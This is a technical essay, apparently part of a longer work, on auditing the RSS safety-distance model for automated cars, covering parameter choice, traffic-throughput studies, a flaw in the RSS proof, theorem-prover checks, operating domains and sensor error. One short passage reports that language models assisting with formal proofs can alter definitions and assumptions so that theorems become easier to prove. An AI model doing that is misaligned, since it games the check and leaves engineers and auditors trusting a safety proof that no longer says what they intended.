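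Intel's starting values aren't a true worst case either, because the front car's assumed braking is well below the 12 m/s² that Intel says modern cars can reach. The values are cautious because Intel assumes that several unfavourable events happen at once. A developer could therefore defend a shorter distance by showing that this combination is very rare. But that argument would be statistical, and a crash outside the assumptions would no longer contradict anything the developer had proved.

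### Who should choose

Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* proposes that industry and standards bodies agree on the values, probably with help from regulators. Weast expects the values to vary by country, because a safe distance means something different in Germany than in Italy.

Regulators can set such numbers, as UN Regulation 157 does for cut-ins. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) uses the regulation's 0.35 seconds and 6 m/s² as a simulated driver's reaction time and braking. With those two values and Intel's values for the other parameters, the RSS distance at 25 m/s would be 27 metres, though the regulation doesn't recommend its two values for everyday following.

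Who sets each number should probably depend on what it describes. The developer should measure response time and minimum braking, which are properties of its own car, and an assessor should check the measurements on worn tyres and with the computers under heavy load. Limits on how hard the car in front might brake, or how sharply a neighbouring car might swerve, are assumptions about other people, who bear part of the risk if those assumptions are wrong. Regulators should set these limits, using measurement methods agreed by standards bodies, because developers benefit from assuming mild behaviour.

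## Measuring whether the envelope is too cautious

A common criticism of safety envelopes is that a car that always keeps a safe distance can't fit into real traffic. With Intel's starting values, RSS requires a gap of 89 metres at 25 m/s, and other drivers will move into a gap that long. Each time one does, the car slows down to restore the distance, and then another driver moves in. Everyone behind has to slow down too, and a driver who doesn't expect the braking may hit the car from behind. Althoff and Lösch, in *Can Automated Road Vehicles Harmonize with Traffic Flow*, report that some people therefore advocate deliberately following at an unsafe distance, because they think cut-ins are more dangerous.

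### Human driving with a machine's reaction time

Althoff and Lösch tested this criticism on recordings that a US government programme made in Los Angeles in June 2005. Cameras tracked 6,101 vehicles on a 640-metre stretch of the US 101 motorway and 2,442 on Lankershim Boulevard, a city street with traffic lights. They assumed that every vehicle was automated but drove exactly as its human driver had. They changed only the reaction time, from 2 seconds for a person to 0.3 seconds for a machine. They chose 2 seconds as a compromise, since most people react in about a second but take more than two to reach full braking. They based the 0.3 seconds on their own experience with automated vehicles.

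The calculated safe distance for a car at speed v behind one at speed u was vδ + (v² − u²)/2a, where δ is the reaction time and a is the braking deceleration of both cars, set at 8 m/s². The table gives the share of recorded moments at which the gap was shorter than this distance.

| Situation | Human, 2 s | Machine, 0.3 s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US 101, following in lane | 61.02% | 1.09% |
| US 101, just before another vehicle merges | 28.88% | 0.00% |
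| US 101, just after the merge | 78.60% | 14.12% |
| Lankershim Boulevard, following in lane | 51.63% | 3.26% |
| Lankershim Boulevard, just before a merge | 23.55% | 0.89% |
| Lankershim Boulevard, just after the merge | 48.29% | 10.62% |

These percentages leave out gaps of more than five times the safe distance. That cut-off is much shorter for the machine, so its percentages cover only close traffic and, if anything, make it look worse. The exact reaction time matters little, since the machine's share on US 101 rises only to 1.46 percent at 0.4 seconds.

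Althoff and Lösch conclude that an automated car can be safe while keeping the same gaps people do, without leaving extra room for others to cut into. They also found that drivers often merge into gaps that are already too short, so a short gap doesn't prevent cut-ins. But the table also partly supports the critics, because merging drivers seem to prefer longer gaps. On US 101, 61 percent of ordinary gaps were too short for a human driver, compared with 29 percent of the gaps that drivers merged into, although some of the drivers behind may have made room for them.

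A cut-in still leaves the automated car too close in 10 to 14 percent of cases. Althoff and Lösch suggest the car could start slowing as soon as it detects the cut-in. They consider it unreasonable to brake fully just to restore the gap immediately.

### How much depends on equal brakes

When both cars travel at the same speed, the braking terms in Althoff and Lösch's formula cancel, leaving only vδ, the speed times the reaction time. At 25 m/s the required gap is then 7.5 metres, about a twelfth of the 89 metres that Intel's values give. Althoff and Lösch get a smaller gap because they use a shorter reaction time and assume that the rear car brakes as hard as the front car and doesn't accelerate while it reacts.

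Le Vine, Kong and colleagues (2017), in *Vehicle automation and freeway ‘pipeline’ capacity*, ran a similar test on the same US 101 recordings, using only cars following other cars. They assumed the front car brakes at 8.6 m/s² and varied how hard the rear car brakes. When the rear car braked at 5 m/s², which they treat as the boundary between normal and emergency braking, many more of the recorded gaps were too short.

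| Reaction time | Rear car brakes at 8.6 m/s² | Rear car brakes at 5 m/s² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 s | 0.3% | 2.9% |
| 0.5 s | 1.5% | 12.5% |
| 1 s | 13.9% | 33.7% |
| 1.75 s | 49.3% | 63.5% |

The row for half a second is probably the most realistic, because Dehler and colleagues' figure for a complete onboard system is about half a second, excluding the 0.3 seconds they added for their road tests. In that row, the human driver's gap was too short at one moment in eight for an automated car that plans to brake at 5 m/s².

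The recordings also come from slow traffic, which averaged 18 to 26 miles per hour (8 to 11.5 m/s). The extra distance that weaker brakes require grows with the square of the speed. With these two braking rates it is about 4 metres at 10 m/s and 26 metres at 25 m/s, so the result may not hold for fast motorway traffic.

Assuming that both cars brake equally hard also leaves no margin for variation between cars. Le Vine and colleagues simulated 10 million emergency stops at 70 miles per hour, drawing each car's braking rate at random from the same distribution. If the follower's gap was only the distance it covered during its reaction time, as Althoff and Lösch's formula permits at equal speeds, it hit the car ahead in half of the stops. Adding only about 9 metres to the gap reduced the risk to one in a million. However, the distribution came from 34 test stops by one model of car on dry roads,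 and brakes and tyres vary more in ordinary traffic.

Le Vine and colleagues also measured the gaps that drivers on US 101 moved into, which averaged 33 metres in the slowest period and 46 metres in the fastest. Intel's starting values require about 22 and 33 metres at those speeds, roughly 70 percent of the average gap. In congested traffic, then, even the cautious RSS distance leaves too small a gap for the average cut-in. Bolder drivers would still move into it, though the averages don't show how many.

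### The distance drivers keep in cities

German law requires drivers to leave enough room to stop if the vehicle in front brakes suddenly. Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues (2022), in *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior*, measured how strictly people follow this rule, using Waymo's published data from six American cities. They used the American three-second rule as a stand-in for the legal distance. A driver who stayed three seconds behind the vehicle in front scored 1, and a driver at half that distance scored 0.5. They averaged each driver's score over each recorded scenario.

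Across 14,317,443 data points, the mean score was 0.867. More than half of the drivers complied fully, and almost 80 percent scored at least 0.75. These drivers look more careful than those on US 101 partly because of how they were scored. Anyone with no vehicle within three seconds ahead scored 1, while Althoff and Lösch left out the longest gaps.

Three seconds at 50 km/h is about 42 metres, and RSS with Intel's starting values requires 41, so the study also serves as a rough test of those values in city traffic. A little under half of the drivers followed at a shorter distance at some point, though most not by much. An RSS car would be noticeably more cautious than these drivers, but not an extreme outlier.

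### How many cars fit in a lane

Longer gaps reduce the number of cars a lane can carry per hour. Each car takes up its own length plus the gap in front of it. Dividing that distance by the speed gives the time between cars, which determines how many can pass per hour. Le Vine and colleagues calculated this capacity for motorways where every car is automated and obeys the American legal rule that drivers must be able to stop within the distance they can see. They assumed a reaction time of 0.4 seconds.

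| Who is driving, and under what rule | Vehicles per lane per hour at 70 mph |
| --- | --- |
| People, according to the US *Highway Capacity Manual* | 1,400 |
| People, according to a standard traffic simulation | 2,470 |
| Automated cars that brake at up to 5 m/s² | 1,893 |
| Automated cars that can also stop for an object hidden by the car ahead, braking at 8.6 m/s² | 1,501 |
| Automated cars that brake fully, with a one-in-a-million risk of hitting a front car that makes an emergency stop | 4,108 |
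| Automated cars that brake no harder than a high-speed train | 132 |

The two estimates for human drivers differ so much that the 5 m/s² cars could have higher or lower throughput than human drivers. The effect of braking strength is much clearer. Automated cars can achieve much higher throughput than human drivers only if they are ready to brake close to their physical limit, even with passengers who may be asleep or holding hot coffee. Limiting braking for comfort reduces throughput more than a strict safety requirement does. Accepting a crash risk of one in ten thousand instead of one in a million would raise throughput by only 8 percent.

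The same calculation with Intel's starting values gives about 870 vehicles per hour at 70 miles per hour. The maximum at any speed is about 1,070, less than half the manual's maximum of 2,400 for human drivers. With Althoff and Lösch's assumptions, the figure at 70 miles per hour is about 7,400. The critics are therefore right about throughput if every car uses RSS with the starting values, but not if the cars react quickly and brake as hard as they can. The effect on a whole motorway should be small either way while only a few cars are automated.

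Manufacturers have little reason to correct an envelope that keeps cars too far apart. Le Vine and colleagues point out that when a car follows closely, the traffic behind it gets most of the benefit, while its own occupants save almost no time and its manufacturer may be liable for a crash. American laws against impeding traffic typically allow slowing down for safety.

### Braking for cars that stay in their lane

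A car is also too cautious if it brakes when nothing is about to happen. Mattas and colleagues compared simulated driver models, including one that obeys RSS with a response time of 0.75 seconds and braking of 6 m/s² for both cars. They first replayed 99 severe cut-ins from the highD recordings. The RSS driver avoided a crash in all 99, as the real drivers had, while the reaction-time driver from UN Regulation 157 crashed in 9.

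They then replayed 243,897 cases in which two cars drove in neighbouring lanes and neither left its lane, and counted any braking by the models as unnecessary. The RSS driver braked in 786 cases, or about 1 in 310. At 100 such cases an hour, it would brake unnecessarily about once every three hours. The researchers' own Fuzzy Safety Model braked in 15,782 cases, 20 times as many.

RSS looks much better on these counts alone, but the RSS driver braked hard or not at all, and in one case it slowed by 25 m/s. The Fuzzy Safety Model usually braked gently, and braked hard less often than the real drivers did. Mattas and colleagues expect the RSS driver's hard braking to surprise other drivers and disturb traffic. They also think different parameter values would change how hard the RSS driver brakes, but not this all-or-nothing pattern.

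In some simulated cut-ins, the RSS driver crashed because it braked. A much slower car just ahead in the next lane drifted gradually into the ego vehicle's lane. The ego vehicle would have passed before the other car entered its lane if it had kept its speed, but the RSS driver braked and the two collided. None of the other models had this problem.

These results partly reflect how the researchers implemented RSS. Their driver had to brake whenever the danger continued after it had stopped moving sideways, whereas RSS generally lets a car holding its lane carry on. They also assumed sideways acceleration of up to 1 m/s², five times Intel's value. With their settings, two cars holding their lanes perfectly need about 1.4 metres between them, compared with 0.35 metres under Intel's. A version closer to the original RSS would probably brake less often for cars in adjacent lanes.

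### Mobileye's case for braking early

In *Vision Zero*, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose braking earlier and more gently. They cite a study in which cars with collision warnings and automatic emergency braking had 64 percent fewer front-to-rear crashes with injuries. But emergency systems brake at the last moment, some at 1.5 times the force of gravity, and a driver behind may not be able to stop. Manufacturers therefore tune them to avoid almost all false alarms, which makes them miss more real dangers. Mobileye's version starts braking as soon as the gap becomes unsafe and increases the force gradually. A false alarm then does less harm, so engineers can make the system more sensitive and use it at high speed.

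The paper discusses throughput by comparing this system with lower speed limits. Reducing a limit from 50 to 30 km/h lengthens journeys by about two thirds, while Mobileye's system acts only when a driver isn't being careful. This is a good argument against blanket speed reductions, but it doesn't address the criticism of long gaps, and the paper contains no traffic simulation.

Gradual braking also needs more room. Suppose two cars are travelling at 25 m/s. The front car can brake at 8 m/s², and the rear car can brake at 4 m/s² and responds with no delay. The safe distance is 39 metres if the rear car brakes at its full 4 m/s² immediately, and 63 metres if its braking takes two seconds to build up. A driver who keeps the two-second rule, with a gap of 50 metres, would never trigger the abrupt system but would trigger the gradual one. Mobileye would need to measure on the road whether drivers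 would accept more frequent but milder braking.

### Choosing measures for a learned planner

No single number can show whether an envelope is too cautious. An auditor needs at least these five.

| Measure | What to count |
| --- | --- |
| Intervention rate | Proposals that the checker blocks or changes, per hour and per kilometre, with how hard the car brakes |
| False interventions | Interventions in which the planner's own choice would have been safe |
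| Throughput | Vehicles per lane per hour at a given speed, for a stated share of automated cars |
| Cut-ins provoked | Vehicles that merge in front, compared with a human-driven car on the same road |
| Being struck from behind | Rear impacts, and hard braking with another vehicle close behind |

A high intervention rate can mean the planner is bad rather than the envelope too tight. In *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026), a learned policy flew a drone through narrow mazes. The safety layer corrected about two fifths of the policy's proposals, even after training on the full dataset. When the researchers bypassed the layer on one route, the same policy took a turn too fast and hit the wall, so at least that correction was necessary. In another case, adding the layer after training brought the drone to a standstill, while a policy trained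 with the layer kept moving. An intervention rate measured with one planner therefore doesn't apply to another.

Rerunning a scenario without the checker is a good way to find possible false interventions, but the absence of a crash doesn't prove that an intervention was false. The car in front might have braked but happened not to. Mattas and colleagues counted every braking as false if the neighbour stayed in its lane. Pek and Althoff counted interventions as justified when the human driver was following too closely, even if no crash occurred. Pek and Althoff's approach is better suited to an envelope, which exists to guard against rare events. Auditors should still report both counts, because passengers and other drivers experience both kinds of intervention as needless braking.

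The type of intervention matters as much as the number. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier checker for obstacle detection could reduce performance substantially even when the learned software made no mistakes. That checker could respond only with a full stop, which can itself be a hazard. In the new design, the checker sends the planner the limits its plan broke, requests another plan, and overrides the planner only if that plan also fails.

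Tests of a safety envelope should measure both safety and progress. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) tested a layer that refines and checks the output of a learned planner on 220 simulated routes. Collisions fell from 117 to 97, or 17 percent. The car also completed more of its routes, so collisions per kilometre fell further, by 31 percent, from 8.19 to 5.62. On 36 of the routes, the researchers removed only the check for overlap with other road users. Collisions rose from 10 to 17, while the distance driven changed by less than 0.2 percent. The check therefore reduced progress very little, though any checker would have many real dangers to catch with a planner that crashes several times per kilometre.

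The benefits and drawbacks of an envelope are both harder to detect with a better planner. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) added a clearance check to an existing planner in 50 simulated scenarios. In one, the car passed a pedestrian at 1.12 metres instead of 0.73, with no loss in its driving score. Across all 50, most differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers describe the disruption as limited, but a moderate disruption could go undetected in a sample this small.

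Average or minimum distance is a poor substitute for these measures. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that its checker sharply reduced collisions while often letting cars come closer together, because it intervened selectively instead of keeping them far apart. An auditor who judged the checker by minimum distance would have wrongly concluded that it made driving more dangerous.

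Recordings of human traffic can't show how many cut-ins the automated car's own gap would provoke. Measuring that takes road trials, or simulated drivers who respond realistically. The crash count should also include every rear impact, whoever was at fault. Le Vine and colleagues note that in most American jurisdictions, courts presume that the driver behind was negligent, so a company that reports only the crashes its cars caused could leave out most of the harm from needless braking.

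## Checking the proof for missing cases

Other drivers soon notice when a safety envelope is too cautious, but a fault that permits a collision can go unnoticed for years. It matters only in rare situations, and the proof gives engineers a reason not to look for it.

A proved rule can fail to prevent a collision because the proof contains an error, because one of its assumptions is false on the road, or because nobody modelled the situation. An auditor has to find out which cause applies, since the remedies differ. Engineers can correct a proof at a desk. A false assumption requires a different assumed value or a way to detect when the assumption fails. An unmodelled situation requires a new rule or a limit on where the car may drive.

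### A collision halfway through the braking

In 2019, Philip Koopman and Beth Osyk of Edge Case Research and Jack Weast of Intel examined the RSS following distance in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*. Because Intel owned Mobileye and paid for the research, the faults they report are more credible, though their optimism about the remedy is a little less so.

Their first finding concerns a case that Hasuo also noted later, in which the rear car has better brakes than the front car. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s, 20 metres behind one travelling at 20 m/s. The developer has set B, the front car's hardest braking, at 3 m/s² and b, the rear car's least braking, at 10 m/s². The response time is 1 second and, for simplicity, the rear car doesn't accelerate during it.

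The front car now brakes at 3 m/s² and needs 66.7 metres to stop. The rear car travels 30 metres before it reacts and 45 metres while braking, or 75 metres in all. The formula therefore gives a safe distance of 8.3 metres. The gap of 20 metres counts as safe, and the rear car should stop 11.7 metres behind the front one.

In fact the cars collide. When the rear car starts to brake, the gap is down to 8.5 metres and is closing at 13 m/s. The rear car slows faster than the front car, but not fast enough, and hits it at a closing speed of about 7 m/s (25 km/h), about 1.85 seconds after the front car began braking. The formula misses the collision because it compares only where the cars stop. In the calculation, the rear car passes through the front car, and the front car passes back through it just before the rear car stops.

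Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues exclude this case in the middle of the original proof, where they mention that b is smaller than B. Neither the lemma that contains the formula nor the definition of safe distance it relies on includes this condition. Shortly afterwards they suggest a larger b for robotic cars, which can brake more effectively than people, without warning that b must stay below B. So the reasoning is sound for the case it covers, but the lemma as printed is too broad.

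The fault comes from the settings, not from how hard the front car brakes. If the developer had set B to 10 m/s², the formula would have required 55 metres, which is more than enough when the front car brakes at only 3 m/s².

A developer could easily choose a low B for lorries. Singh and colleagues, for example, took a maximum of 3.2 m/s² for lorries from recordings of German motorways. Suppose a car that brakes at 6 m/s² follows such a lorry, both are travelling at 25 m/s, and the other parameters have Intel's starting values. The original formula gives a safe distance of zero, but the car needs about 11 metres.

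Koopman and colleagues repair the formula by adding a second distance. Let w be the speed at which the rear car is closing on the front car when the response time ends:

w = v − u + (a + B)ρ

If w is positive and b is greater than B, the safe distance is the larger of the original d and this expression, here in simplified form:

(v − u)ρ + ½(a + B)ρ² + w²/2(b − B)

The gap shrinks by the first two terms during the response time, and by the last term from then until the speeds match. In the example, the terms add up to 10 + 1.5 + 12.1, or about 23.6 metres, so the repaired formula correctly classifies a 20-metre gap as too short.

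Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff, researchers in Munich, solved the same problem before RSS existed. Their 2016 paper, *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, sorts all pairs of braking cars by where the rear car would stop. If it would stop short of the front car's starting position, there is no collision. If it would stop beyond the front car's final position, the cars must collide. If it would stop in between, they collide only when the rear car is faster, brakes harder and comes to rest sooner, and the gap is no more than w²/(2(b − B)). The paper assumes an instant reaction, so w is the difference in speed.

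The 2019 repair omits the condition that the rear car stops first. Suppose the front car in the example is travelling at 5 m/s instead of 20. It stops long before the rear car does, so the safe gap can be calculated from their stopping positions alone, and 71 metres is enough. The repaired formula requires 82.5 metres because it treats both cars as if they could brake past a standstill and into reverse. This error makes the required gap longer than necessary, which is safe, but an auditor should check a correction as carefully as the original.

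### What theorem provers confirmed and corrected

Rizaldi and colleagues wrote their proof in Isabelle, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and earlier results. Rizaldi and Immler (2020) later placed it under the same title in a public archive, where anyone can rerun the check.

In *Modeling and Analysing Cyber-Physical Systems in HOL-CSP*, Crisafulli, Taha and Wolff used Isabelle to analyse RSS and found "substantial shortcomings" in its written proof. On their reading, the proof relies on the inference that two cars can't have touched during an interval if the front car is ahead at the start and at the end. To show how this can fail, they drew pairs of braking curves that cross and then cross back. They also objected that the proof mentions, but doesn't deal with, the abrupt change in a car's motion when it stops.

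The criticism is a little harsh, because the RSS paper does compare the two cars' speeds between the start and the end, though only for cars braking at exactly the worst-case rates. It omits the short argument that the cars stay further apart at every moment if the front car brakes more gently or the rear car brakes harder.

The theorem still holds. Crisafulli and colleagues proved it in about 700 lines by showing that the gap always stays above v²/2b − u²/2B, the distance the rear car would need if it reacted instantly. With Intel's starting values and both cars at 25 m/s, that is 39 of the 89 metres. They extended the result to any number of cars in a lane in about 100 more lines, and here they agreed with the RSS paper that this step is easy.

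The proof for sideways movement was much harder and needed 64 separate cases. It covers a rule that Crisafulli and colleagues wrote themselves, so it is evidence that such a rule can work, but it doesn't verify Mobileye's version.

They also proved that a shorter distance is safe if the formula uses the rear car's current acceleration instead of the maximum. With a response time of 1 second and braking limits of 5.8 and 11 m/s², a car holding a steady 110 km/h needs 69 metres instead of 90. Strauss and Mitsch proved that no distance shorter than the RSS one is safe, but the two results are consistent because Strauss and Mitsch let the rear car accelerate as hard as it can during the response time. The shorter distance depends on the assumption that no outside force changes the car's acceleration, so Intel's point about cars speeding up downhill applies here too.

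Neither group's proof could have exposed the collision at 1.85 seconds. Strauss and Mitsch list b < B among their starting conditions, and Crisafulli and colleagues get the same effect by using the same B as the braking limit for both cars. A theorem prover establishes that a conclusion follows from its conditions, but people must judge whether those conditions suit a particular car.

People also have to check that the proved statement is the one they wanted. The safe-distance formula printed in Strauss and Mitsch's paper has ½a where RSS has ½aρ², presumably because of a misprint. The two terms are equal when the response time ρ is 1 second, but at 2 seconds, with an acceleration of 3.5 m/s², the printed term gives 1.75 metres instead of 7. An engineer who copied the printed formula into a checker would be relying on an unproved formula.

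Language models add to this risk when they help write proofs, since they can make a theorem easier to prove by changing a definition. *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (2026) examined one such project, a proof about the controller for two water tanks. Of 100 named declarations, 16 no longer matched the original outline. The differences included changed definitions, added or altered assumptions, and different treatment of boundary cases.

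*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) points out that mathematicians don't re-examine their definitions for every theorem, because the whole field shares them. Engineers have no shared definition of a term like "minimum braking", which depends on the car and the road.

### Hills, bends and worn brakes

The RSS formula reduces the physics of braking to two numbers, b and B. Koopman and colleagues went through what determines them.

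A car's maximum braking force is the friction coefficient between its tyres and the road times the force pressing the car onto the road. Some tyres have a coefficient above 1, so the front car may be able to brake harder than 1 g (9.8 m/s²). On a downhill slope, gravity works against the brakes, and if the slope is gentle, the maximum deceleration is roughly g times the difference between the friction coefficient and the gradient. On ice with a coefficient of 0.1, a 10 percent slope reduces this to about zero, so a moving car will slide to the bottom however large a gap it has kept.

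Bends matter because the tyres use the same grip for turning and braking. If they can supply 8 m/s² in total and the bend takes 5, about 6.2 is left for braking. Brakes also fade when they overheat and weaken when they get wet, and tyres grip less when they are cold, worn or overinflated. The front car may have better tyres or brakes than expected for its model. Even on the same stretch of road, the front car may brake on a cleared track in the snow while the car behind, slightly to one side, is on ice.

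Conditions can also change after braking begins. The RSS proof still holds as long as the rear car's braking never falls below b, so b has to be the weakest braking available anywhere in the next hundred metres or so. A value based only on the road under the wheels is too high if the car then reaches a patch of ice.

Koopman and colleagues describe an extreme case in a steep valley. A car starts down on dry road, hits ice halfway and slides to the bottom. The car ahead has already slid through the valley and partway up the other side. The car ahead then slides backwards and hits the following car, even though the following car had kept a long distance.

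They also list events that would defeat the guarantee. The table sorts most of them by what goes wrong.

| Event | What goes wrong | What engineers could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A falling boulder stops the front car | False assumption: it brakes harder than B | Raise B, or state how rare this is |
| Sudden ice or a spilled cargo | False assumption: the rear car can't reach b | Lower b, and slow down where ice is likely |
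| The rear car's brakes fail | False assumption about b | Backup brakes and regular tests |
| The front car slides backwards | Unmodelled in the single-lane proof; full RSS has a rule, but it needs both cars to be able to brake | Keep off icy hills |
| Another car cuts in too close | Unmodelled in the single-lane proof; full RSS assumes the other driver corrects it | Begin slowing as the other car moves across |
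| The front car swerves around a much slower vehicle | False assumption that the front car keeps its own safe distance | Leave a longer gap where the view ahead is blocked |

None of these events shows an error in the proof. More mathematics of the same kind wouldn't help with most of them, and a more realistic model would make the proof harder. Strauss and Mitsch note that adding tyre friction would leave their equations without an exact solution and require more advanced methods of proof.

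### Many small operating domains

To show the drawback of using a single set of values for every road, Koopman and colleagues calculated the gap required between two cars at 25 m/s, with a response time of half a second and acceleration of up to 0.3 g. The table gives part of their result.

| Rear car can brake at | Front car brakes at up to 0.3 g | Front car brakes at 0.7 to 1 g | Front car brakes at over 1 g |
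| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 to 0.1 g (ice) | 621 m | 695 m | 727 m |
| 0.1 to 0.3 g | 264 m | 338 m | 370 m |
| 0.3 to 0.4 g | 26 m | 100 m | 132 m |
| 0.6 to 1 g | 2 m | 41 m | 72 m |

On ice, the gap is always more than half a kilometre. The largest gap, 727 metres, takes 29 seconds to cover at that speed, and no other driver would tolerate it on a dry summer road.

Their remedy is to divide the operational design domain into many small ones, which they call micro operational design domains. One might cover flat, dry roads and another steep, icy roads. Engineers prove the rule separately for each domain, using the worst values that can occur in it, and can confirm the result on a test track at those values. While driving, the software switches between domains as conditions change. If the car is outside all of them, it enters a defensive domain, where it usually stops.

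Splitting a domain further is worthwhile only if it shortens the gap in a common situation and the car can tell which of the resulting domains it is in. A developer could start with a few very cautious domains, for instance with speeds below 20 km/h, and add less restrictive ones as engineers validate them.

This moves the uncertainty from the formula to the choice of domain. Each proof now holds only if the software has selected a domain that matches the road. Koopman and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem only to move the uncertainty, but they argue that it is easier to handle there because the software can draw on background knowledge. When the temperature is near freezing, the software can switch to an icy domain before a bridge without having detected any ice. If a ball rolls into the street, the software can assume that a child will follow. Koopman and colleagues left the mathematics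 of these switches for later work.

The argument is reasonable, since one question about the road is easier to test than dozens of uncertain numbers in a formula. But if the answer is wrong, a car could keep the 41-metre gap meant for good brakes on a surface where it can brake at only 0.3 g, which would leave it 59 metres too close.

Switching between domains creates another difficulty because the RSS proof assumes that the car starts with a safe gap. A car that enters the icy domain 41 metres behind another doesn't have one unless it is already travelling at under 5 m/s. An auditor should therefore ask for a proof that the car can get safely from each domain to the next, as well as a proof for each domain.

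### Mobileye's list of crash scenarios

Another way to look for gaps is to start from real crashes. In *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios*, Mobileye applied RSS to 37 scenarios that the American road-safety regulator had compiled from 2004 crash data. These scenarios account for about 99.4 percent of crashes involving light vehicles. Mobileye concluded that RSS covers all of them that involve more than one road user.

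The 99.4 percent figure applies to the regulator's list. RSS covers a smaller share because Mobileye leaves out vehicle failures, loss of control and collisions with stationary objects, and Mobileye doesn't calculate that share. It discusses 14 scenarios individually and leaves roads without a clear layout for a later article.

Here, RSS "covers" a scenario if it can determine who was responsible. For instance, Mobileye gives four kinds of rear-end crash the same verdict, that the rear car failed to make the proper response. Under the stated assumptions, a car that obeys RSS would avoid those crashes. In an unsafe cut-in, the driver who merged is responsible under RSS. The car behind must make a moderate effort to avoid the collision, but the scenario counts as covered even if that effort fails.

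Mobileye's own discussion of left turns suggests that people would not always reach the same verdicts as RSS, though it aimed to show that they would. If a car turns across oncoming traffic while the oncoming car still has room to stop, RSS can put all the blame on the oncoming car, but Mobileye admits that people would often partly blame the turning car. It replies that RSS never clears the automated car when a person would blame it. This is true if the automated car is the oncoming one, but not if it is the one turning.

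The rule for hidden pedestrians has a similar problem. A car is not responsible for hitting someone who emerges from behind an obstacle if it didn't accelerate during its response time, then braked, and was slower on average than the pedestrian from when the pedestrian could first be seen until the impact. A child who runs out at 10 km/h from a metre beside the car's path reaches that path in 0.36 seconds, before a car with a one-second response time has begun to brake. The car is responsible unless it was travelling at less than 10 km/h. An RSS car can therefore be responsible for a collision, although Mobileye writes in the same paper that such a car "will never cause an accident".

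Hasuo shows how reasoning from responsibility can remove a case from a proof. The two-car following scenario excludes anything that arrives from outside, such as a comet, because the car wouldn't be responsible for the result. Hasuo points out that RSS excludes reckless cut-ins by the same logic. But reckless cut-ins happen every day, so an auditor who cares about injuries should count them.

Theorems about all traffic depend even more on other people's behavior. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* states that its result requires every vehicle and pedestrian to follow the rules. Manufacturers can install a checker to enforce compliance in vehicles, but they can't enforce it for pedestrians this way.

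### An audit procedure

1. Write out the theorem with every condition it needs, including any that appear only inside the proof. Compare the conditions with the settings that the software permits. For RSS, this shows at once whether b can exceed B.

2. Calculate the positions of both vehicles throughout the manoeuvre, for the full range of settings, and look for contact from any starting gap that the rule classes as safe. A spreadsheet is enough to find the collision at 1.85 seconds.

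3. Check the proof with a theorem prover, then have a person compare the definitions and assumptions in the checked file with the original safety claim. If a step is missing, record it as unfinished work, as *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* did. Turning it into an assumption would complete the proof without making the car any safer.

4. For each assumption, list the events that would make it false within the operational design domain, and estimate how often they occur. Include slopes, bends, worn parts and changes of surface during braking. The same list should cover sensor errors, since Crisafulli and colleagues found that RSS assumes perfect sensors.

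5. Go through crash records and note for each scenario whether the rule would prevent the crash, would only decide who was responsible, or doesn't apply. Report the share of crashes in each group.

6. Test the real car at the points where the proof switches from one argument to another. Crisafulli and colleagues derived four groups of tests from their proof in this way. All four start with the gap below the RSS distance but above the distance needed with an instant reaction, which means between 39 and 89 metres in the example with Intel's values. The car must then brake at b or harder. They recommend spreading tests evenly over this range, and adding some in which the gap suddenly shrinks because the front car has crashed.

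7. Monitor the assumptions once the car is on the road. Strauss and Mitsch used a tool that derives a monitor from the proved model and raises an alarm when the measured motion is impossible under that model. An alarm means that the proof no longer applies, and it may come too late to help a car that is already on ice. Engineers should add the cause to the list from step 4, and repeat the audit whenever they change a setting or extend the car's operating domain.

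## Allowing for sensor error

Every proof discussed so far takes the positions and speeds of other road users as given. In a real car those numbers come from perception software, most of it neural networks trained on camera, radar and lidar data. As Hasuo notes, perception errors can make the values in the RSS conditions wrong. The proof then no longer rules out a crash. Suppose one car is following another, both at 25 m/s, and the safe distance is 89 metres, as it is with Intel's starting values. If the software measures an 80-metre gap as 90 metres, the checker applies the rule correctly but lets the car carry on when it should brake. If the software misses the front car entirely, the checker doesn't apply the rule to it at all.

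### Comfort errors and safety errors

Perception can miss an object, report one that isn't there, misjudge a position or speed, or misread a meaning, such as the colour of a traffic light. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues apply two standards to these errors, one for comfort and one for safety.

For comfort, the planner's choice must, with a stated probability, be nearly as good as the one it would make with perfect information. Accuracy in metres is a poor guide to this. If a car is driving at 30 m/s and a stopped vehicle is 150 metres ahead, a sideways error of 5 metres in the vehicle's measured position is under 3.5 percent of the distance. But that error can make a vehicle parked beside the road appear to be blocking the lane, or the reverse, and if the lane is blocked, the car must start braking at 3 m/s² immediately. The researchers therefore measure positions relative to the lanes.

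A sensor error affects safety only if it makes a dangerous situation look safe (a miss) or a safe one look dangerous (a ghost). For example, Weast says the car can safely overlook an object 50 metres off the side of the road. Weast also considers ghosts merely uncomfortable as long as other drivers keep a safe distance. Most drivers on US 101 didn't, so the RSS paper seems right to count ghosts as dangerous.

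### How independence reduces the testing

The RSS paper's target is at most one safety-critical sensing mistake in a billion hours. Testing this target directly runs into the mileage problem described earlier, but developers can at least test new perception software on old recordings, because the car's own driving has little effect on what its sensors pick up.

To reduce the amount of data, the paper proposes three subsystems built separately on different technologies. Each decides whether the situation is dangerous, and the car follows the majority. A mistake then requires at least two subsystems to be wrong in the same way. The paper assumes that for any two of them:

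P(both wrong) ≤ c × P(first wrong) × P(second wrong)

If the errors are independent, c is 1. If each subsystem has a probability *p* of a miss, the three possible pairs add up to at most 3cp² for misses. Ghosts add up to the same amount, so the total is at most 6cp². If *p* is one in 100,000 hours and c is 1, that is at most 0.6 mistakes per billion hours. Each subsystem therefore needs about 100,000 hours of data, or about 300,000 hours without a mistake for 95 percent confidence.

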